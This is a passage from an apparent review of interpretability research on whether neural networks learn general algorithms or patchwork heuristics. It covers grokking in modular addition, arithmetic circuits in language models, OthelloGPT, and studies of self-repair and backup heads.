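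Sheppard and colleagues describe the evidence from newer models as mixed. They cite findings that language models represent things like colours, days of the week and counts in smooth, regular arrangements, but also a 2026 study by Dong and colleagues in which GPT-5 followed instructions 18.3% less well after changes to the prompt that did not affect its meaning. Sheppard and colleagues suggest that models may represent well-covered topics cleanly and sparsely covered ones in fragments.

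If so, more data should help, at least where more is available. In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) found that standard networks learn to handle new combinations of familiar task components as data and model size grow, provided that the training examples cover the range of tasks well enough. A network that treated every combination as a separate case would fail on new ones, so the result is evidence against the most extreme kind of fracture. Moderate fracture is still possible, because a few overlapping methods could also handle the new combinations.

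### New knowledge as a test

Kumar and colleagues' most testable prediction is that fracture is worst at the borders of knowledge, because new scientific ideas are by definition rare in the training data. They expected this fracture to make models clumsy with unfamiliar material. In November 2026, Sheppard and colleagues still argued that real creativity requires representations whose regularities extend beyond the observed data.

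That same month, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture in the theory of computation that had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs. They concern the permanent of a matrix, which has the same formula as the determinant but without the minus signs. They show that, for matrices of ordinary numbers, the permanent cannot be calculated with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially with the size of the matrix, whereas the determinant can. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in *VP ≠ VNP* (November 2026), called this "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year".

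Such a proof counts against the predicted weakness, at least in mathematics. Specialists had failed to find one for more than four decades, so the models could not have copied it from their training data. But mathematics may be an unusually favourable case. A new theorem can depend on an unfamiliar combination of well-documented techniques, and a system can make many attempts and discard those that fail a check. Both advantages are smaller in a field with few records and no quick way to recognise a right answer.

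The proofs also reveal little about how the models represent mathematics. A correct proof, like a perfect skull image, could come from a well-organised network or from one with many overlapping methods. To tell these apart, researchers could ablate the components a model uses for an algebraic step in one branch of mathematics and check whether it can still perform the same step in another. If it could, the model would have more than one mechanism for that step.

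## Do networks learn general algorithms or collections of special cases?

Researchers can most easily find out how many mechanisms a network has for a calculation when the network does only that calculation. The best-understood example is a small network that adds two numbers the way people add hours on a clock. Four hours after 10 o'clock is 2 o'clock because 14 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 12, which is called addition modulo 12. A network could learn this kind of addition by memorising a table of sums or by finding a method that works for all of them, and researchers have watched one network do both in a single training run.

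### Adding by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer transformer adds modulo 113. They describe the network as placing each number on a circle, adding the two angles and scoring every possible answer by how close its angle is to the sum. The number *a* has the angle 2π*ka*/*P*, where *P* is the modulus and the frequency *k* is a whole number that determines how many times the numbers from 0 to *P* − 1 wind around the circle.

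Take 5 + 4 modulo 7, where the answer is 2. With *k* = 1, neighbouring numbers are about 51.4° apart, so 5 lies at 257.1° and 4 at 205.7°. The angles add up to 462.9°, which is 102.9° after a full turn, and this is the position of 2. The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle instead of the angle itself, and combines them with the identity

cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*

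and a similar one for the sine. Each candidate answer *c* then gets the score cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*P*), which is 1 for the right answer and lower for the others:

| Candidate answer | Score with *k* = 1 | Score with *k* = 2 | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

One frequency is enough to put the right answer first, but only by 0.38. A second frequency raises the lead to 1.60, because numbers that are neighbours on one circle are further apart on the other. With a modulus of 113, a single frequency would give a lead of about 0.0015, which a slight error anywhere in the network could reverse. The network in the study used five of the 56 possible frequencies. The extra frequencies are redundant in a sense, since any one would be enough if the arithmetic were perfect,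 but a sensible designer would include them too.

The evidence for this account is unusually thorough. Waves of the five frequencies accounted for 95% of the variation in the output scores. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a single frequency, and replacing them with the exact formula raised the error by only 3%. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output clearly hurt performance, while removing everything else reduced the error by 70%, so the small part of the network's activity that the algorithm does not explain was mostly noise. The network's input representation also contained a sixth frequency that later layers hardly used. It may be a vestige, but finding out whether it ever had a function would require examining earlier checkpoints.

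### How the general method replaced the memorised one

The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon answered all of these correctly but did badly on the rest. Its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

To find out what happened during the delay, Nanda and colleagues tracked two errors throughout training. The first was the error that remained when they kept only the five final frequencies in the output. The second was the error on the training pairs when they removed those frequencies, which shows how far the network could still rely on memory.

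For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs and did not use the five frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400, the error on the training pairs hardly changed, but the network's correct answers depended increasingly on the frequencies. The general circuit was replacing the memorised table without any visible change in behaviour. Between passes 9,400 and 14,000, weight decay removed most of the remaining table, and the error on unseen pairs fell suddenly. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that the improvement came so late because noise from the memorised solution severely hampered the general one until this clean-up.

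The networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation, and they took much longer with weaker weight decay. Once both methods work, weight decay favours the circular method over a table because the circular method uses the same weights for every sum, while a table needs weights for thousands of unrelated sums. With enough training data, the delay disappeared and training and test error fell together.

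So gradient descent can remove an old mechanism after a better one has taken over, which has never happened to the laryngeal nerve. But the conditions were favourable, because the network had one task with a short exact solution, weight decay was strong, and training continued long after the network stopped making mistakes on its training pairs. A language model learns many tasks at once, and most of them have no short exact solution.

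### Clocks, pizzas and remainders

Other networks seemed to solve the same problem differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59 and named the method above the "clock". It requires multiplying sines and cosines, which attention can do. When they held the attention constant so that it could not multiply them, they found a method they called the "pizza", which averages the positions of the two numbers.

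A clock face shows how this works. Suppose we draw a line between the two hours to be added and mark its midpoint. For 1 and 3, the midpoint lies towards 2. For 12 and 4, it also lies towards 2, but nearer the centre. For 10 and 6, which also add up to 4 on a clock, it lies towards 8, directly opposite 2. All pairs that add up to 4 have their midpoints on the line through 2 and 8, and every other sum has its own line, so the midpoint usually determines the sum.

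The exceptions are hours opposite each other. The midpoint of 11 and 5 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 12 and 6, although the first pair adds up to 4 and the second to 6. With a modulus of 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still give weak signals. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a pizza network to one of its circles, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles of different frequencies it was above 90%, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on the others.

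Each of the three main circles also had a companion on which every angle was doubled. Opposite points on a main circle land on the same spot on its companion, so the companion works best for the pairs that the main circle handles worst. By the end of training, the companions were still visible in the network's representation of numbers but contributed little to its answers. On their own, they gave an accuracy of only 16.7%. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the companions formed early to compensate for the main circles' weakness, and that weight decay later shrank them. If so, the companions began as patches and became vestiges. Ablating them at earlier checkpoints could test this.

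Many of the networks seemed to use neither method. Among networks that solved the task, only 34% of those with one layer and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers counted as circular. These figures may be low partly because the criterion was strict. A network had to score at least 99.5% for how closely its main components matched pure waves. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls circular structure a robust regularity across studies of modular addition.

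McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks and pizzas are versions of one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets you identify a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. A prime modulus has no smaller factors to divide by, but a network can do something similar. Each frequency narrows the answer to a group of numbers that lie close together on its circle, and only the right answer belongs to all the groups.

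The theory also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. If it picks *m* of them at random for a modulus of *n*, the right answer will beat every other by more than a fraction δ of the highest possible score, with probability at least ρ, provided that

*m* > (2 ln *n* − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

Six frequencies are enough for a 90% chance of a lead of one-tenth when the modulus is 113, and 13 are enough when it is a million. Over the same range, a full table of sums would grow from about 13,000 entries to a trillion. The number of frequencies in trained clocks, pizzas and simpler networks did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. However, networks with a single hidden layer and no learned representation of the inputs were an exception. They used every available frequency, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

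They first expected networks to follow the exact theorem, and widened the hypothesis when they found many frequencies that do not divide the modulus. A template this broad could cover mechanisms whose differences matter to anyone trying to edit them. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) later gave more specific support. The researchers analysed all the neurons of one frequency together and found the same disc-shaped arrangement in clock and pizza networks, including two from Zhong's published collection. They conclude that the clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, does not arise naturally in practice.

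Zhong's two example networks still behaved differently at the output. The pizza network's confidence in the right answer depended strongly on the distance between the two inputs, much more than the clock network's did. The networks may share an early representation and process it differently afterwards. Even so, the apparent variety shrank considerably when researchers looked at groups of neurons instead of single ones, and the same may be true of arithmetic in language models.

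### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues argued that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or a memorised table. They found a small set of neurons that each respond to a simple pattern in the inputs or the result. One might become active when the result is between 200 and 290, and another when the result leaves a remainder of 4 on division by 5. Each neuron raises the scores of the answers that fit its pattern, and the right answer usually gets the highest total score, even though no single neuron calculates the sum.

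*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found that it uses two paths in parallel. One estimates the sum at roughly 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1.

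Combining two partial methods for one sum is quite efficient, though it may sound like a kludge. Any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so the answer is right whenever the first path narrows the result to ten consecutive numbers. The schoolbook method works through the digits one after another, whereas a transformer has a fixed number of layers and can do many things at once within each, so a designer building an adder out of a transformer might well choose something similar.

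Nikankin's heuristics can also be exact in combination. Suppose a model adds 347 and 231, and four neurons respond to the result. One fires when the result is even, another when it leaves a remainder of 3 on division by 5, a third when it lies between 500 and 599, and a fourth when its tens digit is 7. By the Chinese remainder theorem, the first two together imply that the last digit is 8. The other two give the hundreds and tens digits, so only 578 fits all four. Examining the neurons separately would reveal four crude rules but not the correct algorithm they form together.

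So narrow rules alone don't make a mechanism a kludge. A set of them is better described as a parallel algorithm if together they give the right answer across the whole range of the task and the network uses the same rules whenever the task comes up. It is a kludge if it works only for the kinds of case that were common in training, or if the network has separate rules for different versions of a task when one set could handle them all without any disadvantage. Unusual inputs test the first condition, and changes of format test the second. Both tests need care, because a model with perfect arithmetic can still fail a word problem by misreading it.

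### Sums digit by digit

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) found some of the organisation a parallel algorithm would need. They studied models that read and write a three-digit number as a single unit, so nothing in the input or output forces the models to treat digits separately. For each digit position, they looked for neurons whose activity depended on the digits being added there. Then they ran the model on 347 + 231 but set the neurons for the units digit to the activity they have during 261 + 512. If the digits have separate circuits, the answer should change from 578 to 573, taking only its last digit from the other sum's answer, 773.

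This happened in 51% of trials with Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. The rates were 33% for the tens digit and 68.5% for the hundreds. In the larger Llama 3 70B, the corresponding rates were only 24%, 15% and 33.5%. When the original answer lost probability, most of it usually went to the answer with only the intended digit changed. The circuits are therefore fairly separate, but a swap often fails to change the answer. The circuits are also large. In Llama 3 8B, about 60% of the neurons in the layers examined belonged to one of them.

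The main experiments left out carries, which are the hard part of adding digit by digit. In a follow-up, the researchers replaced the activity of the units neurons with activity from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 produces a carry. The answer tended to change from 578 to 572, rather than to 582, which would have included the carried 1. The units circuit therefore seems to supply the digit but not the carry, so the model must work out the carry elsewhere. A path that estimates the size of the result, like the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku, could do this, but Baeumel and colleagues did not look for one.

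They also suggest that some of Nikankin's heuristics are pieces of digit circuits. In a small sample, a neuron that responded to even results belonged to the units circuit, and one that responded to results from 900 to 999 belonged to the hundreds circuit. One would expect this match if the bag of heuristics were an organised method examined one neuron at a time. But the match is only suggestive, because the researchers had selected these neurons for their sensitivity to digits.

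### Do the same neurons serve symbols, code and words?

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether language models use the same neurons for a calculation written as symbols, as Python code and as a word problem. They gave three Llama models the same calculations in all three formats and, for each format, ranked the neurons in the later layers by their effect on the answer.

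Some neurons ranked highly in all three formats. The overlap was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer and declined after that, so the less important neurons were more specific to one format. The model could still add and subtract almost normally when the researchers replaced the activity of all but the shared neurons in these layers with average values, as long as they kept a few hundred per layer. Ablating the shared neurons did severe damage, while ablating the same number of random neurons did little.

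The models were nevertheless far from equally good at the three formats, at least in multiplication:

| Model | Symbols | Code | Word problems |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 21.0% | 73.3% | 48.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.0% | 90.3% | 49.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.4% | 96.9% | 65.3% |

To find out why a model can solve a problem in one format but not in another, Naganna and colleagues copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80–85% of those in multiplication. Copying random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the failures come from different activity in a shared circuit rather than from separate circuits.

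The experiment does not fully support this conclusion. The copied activity comes from late layers of a run that solved the problem, so it may already contain the answer. If it does, a successful transplant shows that the formats encode the result in the same way, but the models could still have calculated it differently for each format. In Llama 3 8B, a probe could read the answer from the activations by layer 19 in more than half of cases, and the copied neurons came from layer 16 onwards. It would be more informative to copy only the earliest of these layers, before a probe can detect the answer.

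The neurons' roles were also only partly stable. Naganna and colleagues sorted neurons by type of heuristic, such as responding to a range of results, and a neuron could belong to several types. The types overlapped substantially between formats, but only 30.6% of the shared neurons had exactly the same set of types in all three. The figure was 53.9% for addition and 20.1% for multiplication.

Addition in these models passes the test of reuse reasonably well. Multiplication does worse, though this may be because of how the models prepare a problem for the shared neurons. Either way, some part of the models treats 12 × 7 and its equivalent in code as different problems, which a designer would want to avoid.

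### Which is longer, 110 cm or 1.2 m?

Measurements with units are good for testing models on unusual inputs, because it is easy to create cases where simple rules of thumb disagree. For example, 110 cm has a larger number than 1.2 m but a smaller unit. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) gave seven models thousands of such comparisons.

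An obvious way to compare 110 cm with 1.2 m is to convert both to the same unit, but a model could also compare the numbers and units separately and still be exactly right. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, the difference between the numbers is about 1.96 and the difference between the units is −2. The total is −0.04, so the second length is slightly greater. Two separate cues are therefore enough if the model measures each precisely and weights them equally.

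The models did not seem to do this. They were accurate when the lengths were far apart but much less so when they were close. Sasaki and colleagues tried to predict how strongly one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, preferred one answer over the other. Across all comparisons of metric lengths, the true difference in length explained 69% of the variation in its preference, while knowing only which side had the larger number and which had the larger unit explained 82%. For nearly equal lengths, the true difference explained 2% and those two cues explained 76%.

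The model's errors in close comparisons were therefore systematic. It responded to which number and which unit was larger, but gave too little weight to how much larger they were. Further experiments, which swapped parts of the activations between examples, confirmed that the differences in number and unit affect the answer. Intervening on these differences had a stronger effect than intervening on the two lengths expressed on a common scale.

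This is a better example of a kludge than anything in the addition studies. The rules give the right answer in easy cases, which probably make up most of the comparisons in ordinary text, but fail when they conflict. A more exact method would need only the same two differences, measured more finely, though it is unclear whether it would need more neurons. The models had to answer immediately. A model that wrote out the conversion first could avoid the mistakes even if its mechanism for comparing lengths without writing anything out were no better.

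### What makes a network learn a general rule?

Language models might handle addition better than units because of differences in what training requires. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied this question by examining how models represent the numbers from 0 to 999. It found patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers in every language model examined. The same patterns appeared in older word representations and even in a simple count of how often each number occurs in text.

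A repeating pattern in a model's representation of numbers does not show that the model can use the pattern. Fu and colleagues trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one piece at a time, on the same data. The pattern that repeated every ten numbers was stronger in the LSTM, but a linear probe on the LSTM's representation identified a number's last digit no better than chance. On the transformer, the probe scored 85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. In the LSTM, other variation between numbers with the same last digit obscured the pattern. This is a serious problem for studies that infer an arithmetic mechanism from repeating patterns alone. Nanda's modular addition result is safer because it also rests on ablations.

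The researchers then trained transformers from scratch only on addition. The models read digits in groups of up to three, so in sums of nine-digit numbers, every group of the answer comes from the same small calculation, a sum modulo 1,000 plus a possible carry. Networks trained with different optimisers and random initialisations all learned representations from which a probe could read remainders almost perfectly.

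Sums of three-digit numbers had no such effect. Each number was a single unit, and the task did not involve finding a remainder. There were only about 500,000 different sums, and each network trained on them about 1,000 times. The results depended on the optimiser and the random start. With AdamW, one run eventually generalised to unseen sums and another never did.

In these experiments, networks developed a common structure when one small problem appeared in many larger ones, but not reliably when they could treat each sum separately. Similarly, the networks that Kumar and colleagues trained to draw a single skull never had to reuse symmetry in another picture. Language models need the last digit of a number for sums, dates, prices and page references, but they much less often need to compare lengths such as 110 cm and 1.2 m exactly.

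A model can reuse the same feature in surprisingly different contexts. Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add numbers ending in 6 and 9 is also active in texts that contain no explicit sum. In one, the model had to predict the year of a journal's 36th volume. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year was 1959 + 36, or 1995.

### A network that plays Othello

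In the board game Othello, a player captures a row of the opponent's discs by placing a disc so that the row lies between two of the player's own. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of moves from random games, without giving it the board or the rules. It learned to predict a legal next move about 99.99% of the time.

The network had also learned to keep track of the board. A probe could read from its activations which squares each player held. When the researchers changed this internal record, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. This worked even for positions that cannot occur in any legal game, which is a demanding test of whether the network's rules for finding legal moves work on unusual inputs.

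The way the network updates its record looks much less general. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) describes a neuron that responds when a player has just moved to square A4 and squares B4 and C4 are occupied. The neuron then marks B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to that player. This rule can be wrong because the move to A4 might have captured discs in another direction, so other neurons have to correct it. The rule also doesn't apply to the same arrangement elsewhere on the board. The study tentatively concludes that the network has many such local rules and no single procedure for capturing discs.

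A programmer would write the capturing rule once and apply it to every square in all eight directions. By that standard, the network's solution is fractured in the sense of Kumar and colleagues, because it expresses one regularity in many separate pieces. But a program can repeat instructions in a loop, whereas this transformer treats each square as just another symbol and has no weights it can reuse from square to square. Any network of this design would probably need many separate detectors.

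The repetition is therefore weak evidence of a kludge, but rules that are wrong in some positions and depend on other rules to correct them are stronger evidence. To measure how much of the untidiness the design makes necessary, one could write the weights by hand for a transformer of the same size, with an exact capturing rule for each square and direction. If the rules fit and the network played at least as well as the trained one, that would show that a tidier solution was available and training did not find it.

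## Why do networks hold several mechanisms for one job?

Some of the Othello network's rules seem to correct the mistakes of others. Language models also contain parts that make up for one another. Researchers noticed this when they ablated parts that seemed essential and the models still worked almost as well as before.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

An early example comes from GPT-2 Small, which should continue "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In 2022, Wang and colleagues traced the circuit that does this and found that three of the model's 144 attention heads, called "name movers", copy the right name to the output.

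A language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, before it converts the scores into probabilities. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the right name's logit is normally 2.57 higher than the wrong name's, and that ablating all three name movers changes this difference by only 0.28. Eight other heads, the backup name movers, compensate for the loss. Ablating the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as their separate effects would suggest. We would expect this if the network had more than one way of doing the job.

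The backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular. Gong and colleagues ranked the other 141 heads by how much more each mattered once the name movers were gone, and a backup head ranked above an ordinary head 94% of the time. They then removed other sets of three heads at a similar depth, chosen so that removing them would do similar damage. After those removals, a backup head ranked above an ordinary one only 40% of the time, which is no better than chance.

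McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found something similar in Chinchilla 7B, a model with 32 layers. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts. Often, a later attention layer then contributed more to the answer. They named this effect after the mythical Hydra, which grew new heads when it lost one.

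They also saw a different response in the late MLP layers (the layers of ordinary neurons that alternate with attention). Many of these normally lower the score of the model's top answer, and after the ablation they lowered it less. In the middle of the network, where the effects were strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads on ordinary text instead of selected prompts. They compared a head's direct effect, which is how much its own output raises the score of the correct next word, with how much that score fell after ablation. If a head raises the score by 0.5 but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair accounts for the other 0.3.

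Researchers found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, but it was partial and very noisy. When a given attention head was removed, the rest of the network might offset almost none of the loss on one word and more than all of it on another, where the model did better without the head.

### Repair without a replacement

Part of this recovery is just rescaling by LayerNorm, which divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's size before the transformer turns it into scores. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so LayerNorm divides by a smaller number and the other contributions end up slightly larger. Suppose the right word has a score of 10, of which the head contributes 0.5, and the smaller divisor raises the other contributions by 2%. The remaining 9.5 becomes 9.69, so the score falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5.

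Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. The rescaling happens even when the ablated head is in a model's last layer and no other heads or neurons come after it, so no component has taken over the head's job.

They also describe what they call anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds *x* to a word's score, and a later neuron responds to the head by subtracting 0.7*x*. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3*x*. An experimenter who measured the neuron before and after removing the head would see its contribution rise by 0.7*x* and might conclude that it had replaced the head.

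A few neurons often account for much of this effect, but which ones depends on the text. Rushing and Nanda looked at the words where self-repair was strongest for one head in the model Pythia-160M. Each neuron was among the top ten contributors on at most 16% of those words.

### Spare parts that training never needs

Ordinary training never removes an attention head, so a part that helps only when another is missing does not reduce the training error. McGrath and colleagues remarked that the Hydra effect therefore looks like a waste of parameters.

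Dropout can't fully explain self-repair, because Chinchilla 7B was trained without dropout and still shows self-repair. Wang and colleagues had reasonably suggested that dropout was responsible for the backup heads, since a network that loses random neurons during training benefits from having spares. Dropout may still contribute to self-repair in other models.

McGrath and colleagues speculated that gradient descent itself might occasionally break a component, which would make a spare component useful during training. They called this "natural dropout" and stressed that it was a conjecture. Testing this would require checking successive checkpoints to see whether components break in this way and whether other parts limit the damage when they do.

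A simpler possibility is that the backups also do other jobs. Rushing and Nanda point out that the backup name movers also copy names in other kinds of text. When the researchers gave them the input that the main name movers normally receive, the backups began copying names there too. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many components refine a draft of the answer in their input. A later head adds little if an earlier head has already supplied the name, but supplies the name if it is missing, just as it would in a text where no earlier head had done so.

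On this account, training builds several heads that can copy names because each is useful somewhere, and the protection against ablation is a by-product, which might be called a spandrel. But the account does not fit every component. Rushing and Nanda note that induction heads, which help a model continue a phrase that appeared earlier, do not seem to benefit from self-repair. They also accept that some known circuits depend on a sequence of different steps, which is hard to describe as repeated improvement of a draft.

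### Ablation as a dose

In October 2026, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu proposed in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that when a network seems to repair itself after an ablation, later components have mostly just stopped opposing the removed signal. Earlier experiments compared an intact network with an ablated one, and those two measurements can't show whether a later component switches on when the signal disappears or always responds in proportion to it. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the signal's strength.

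Researchers asked four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in its claim about the subject. In every model, one or two neurons, which the researchers call the core, accounted for more than half of the total effect on the verdict.

The dose, λ, specifies how an experimenter changes the core's activity. A dose of 1 leaves the activity as it is, a dose of −1 replaces it with the core's activity on the partner statement, and a dose of 0 sets it halfway between the two. For example, if a core neuron's activity is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, doses of 1, 0 and −1 on the true statement give activities of 6, 4 and 2.

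A standard ablation sets the neuron to zero, which here is a dose of −2. This removes the evidence for "true" and adds more evidence for "false" than the false statement itself provides. If the two activities were 6 and 5 instead, the same ablation would be a dose of −11. The dose therefore varies from one pair of statements to another, which may be one reason why earlier measurements of self-repair were so noisy.

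At each dose, the researchers measured the contribution *E* of a later component. They replaced the component's activity with its activity on the partner statement and recorded how far the model's preference for the right verdict fell. *E* is positive if the component supports the right verdict and negative if it opposes it. Between doses of 1 and −1, the contributions approximately followed a straight line,

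*E* = own + γλ,

where "own" is the component's contribution at a dose of 0 and γ is the strength of its response to the core. For example, take a component with own = 1 and γ = −3:

| Dose λ | Activity of the core | Contribution *E* |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 6 | −2 |
| 0.5 | 5 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 4 | 1 |
| −1 | 2 | 4 |

This component reduces the preference for the right verdict by 2 in the intact network and increases it by 1 once the core is neutral. Someone who saw only these two values would think the component had begun to compensate, adding 3 units, although its response to the core never changed. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative γ a counterweight. They call one with a positive γ a relay, since it passes on the core's signal.

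The core could influence 81 components. Of these, 68 followed the law, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights. Most of the components were single neurons, and the rest were other directions that the researchers derived from the weights. One counterweight in Gemma-2-9B-it rose from −2.1 to +3.9 as the dose fell.

Ahmad and colleagues selected only components whose output promotes or suppresses words such as "true", "wrong" and "illusion", so finding 52 counterweights and 16 relays doesn't mean that most of a language model counteracts its own conclusions. Other components might have a very different ratio.

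### How strong is the evidence for a standing opposition?

To test the law, the researchers fitted each line to the results at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and used it to predict those at 0.5 and −0.5. The median error was at most 9% of a component's range of response. This is good evidence that the average response is gradual.

The straight-line fit is weaker evidence about any one statement, because the researchers fitted the lines to averages over roughly 500 pairs of statements in each model. If a component switched on abruptly, but at a different dose for each pair, the average could still be nearly straight. Plotting single pairs would help to settle this. The negative contributions in the intact models are stronger evidence, because a spare that stays idle until needed should not work against the right answer beforehand.

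Ahmad and colleagues also applied the method to GPT-2 Small's name circuit. Seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Gong and colleagues describe the backup heads as dormant until the name movers fail, but their measurements also fit counterweights, because they compared the network only with and without the name movers. If own is 3 and γ is −3, for example, a counterweight contributes nothing when the name movers are intact (a dose of 1) and 3 when they are removed (a dose of 0).

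LayerNorm accounted for at most 4.5% of the changes that Ahmad and colleagues checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate of around 30%. The two results need not conflict, because swapping a neuron's activity for its value on a similar statement probably changes the size of the residual stream much less than replacing the output of a whole attention head.

### Why would training build opposing parts?

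The dose law describes self-repair but doesn't explain where its two numbers come from. At a dose of 0, the core is in the same state for a true statement and its false partner, so a component can contribute to the right verdict only if it distinguishes them by some other route. A positive "own" is therefore a sign of real redundancy.

The size of γ is partly predictable from the weights. Components whose input weights line up with the core's output tend to respond more strongly, with a rank correlation between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. The opposition also appeared in versions of the models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, so that training did not create it. But Ahmad and colleagues do not explain why training makes so many of these responses negative.

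One plausible reason is that training penalises overconfidence. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and is right 80% of the time. Its average error is about 0.93 nats if it gives its choice a probability of 99%, but 0.50 if it gives 80%. Several components pushing towards the same answer can make the model overconfident, and a later component that subtracts a share of their total would then reduce the error. McGrath and colleagues asked whether the components that erase earlier output also recalibrate the model's predictions. Other researchers have found neurons that dampen confidence.

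However, weakening the core would also lower the model's confidence, without extra parts. A counterweight is a sensible design if it restrains many signals at once or acts only in certain contexts, but it is a patch if training first made the core too strong and then added the counterweight to correct it. Ahmad and colleagues examined finished models, so their results do not show which came first. They also studied only one task, at a single position in the text.

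### Do different circuits mean different mechanisms?

Self-repair happens after a network is damaged, but some researchers have also looked for multiple mechanisms in undamaged networks, using programs that search for circuits automatically. A typical search cuts connections one at a time and restores only those whose loss noticeably changes the output. The remaining connections form a small circuit that does the task nearly as well as the whole model.

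Two searches often find different circuits, but this is weak evidence that the network has two mechanisms. Suppose ten connections each add 1 to the score of the right answer, and a total of 3 is enough. Any three connections then form a sufficient circuit, so there are 120 such three-connection circuits, and many pairs of them share no connections. But the network has only one mechanism, which adds up ten small contributions. Tiny differences in a search's measurements determine which circuit it returns.

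In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested how misleading such differences can be, using five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence of unrelated words. After "A B C D … A B C", for example, the correct next word is "D". The researchers ran the search with words from each of four frequency bands, from rare to very common, and with a mixture of them. Three searches per model in each of these five conditions gave 75 circuits.

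The circuits showed some signs of specialisation. In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words were larger, and circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. In the largest model, the average Jaccard index was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands, so most of the variation came from the search itself. Between 87% and 93% of the connections that seemed specific to one band turned up in only one of its three searches.

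The supposedly specialised connections for one band of words also improved accuracy on the other bands. The researchers started with a core of connections common to all five conditions and added those specific to one band. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that band and by 73.3 on the others. Adding the same number of random connections raised accuracy by only 1 point. In every model except the smallest, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover at least 99% of the accuracy missing from the core.

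Bayat Makou and colleagues compare the band-specific connections to spandrels. The connections exist in the model, but their apparent specialisation is a by-product of the search, not of training, and the comparison is apt only with that in mind. The apparent specialisation is therefore not evidence of a kludge in the network.

A control experiment showed that the same method can detect real differences. The researchers trained small transformers either to copy an answer from the prompt or to recall one from a memorised table, depending on the prompt's first symbol. Six of these models showed a double dissociation, in which ablating the attention heads above the first layer impaired copying but not recall, while ablating the MLP layers there impaired recall but not copying. The circuits for the two rules had a Jaccard index of only 0.211, compared with 0.789 for circuits from repeated searches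 on the same rule, and the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

### Two circuits for one sentence

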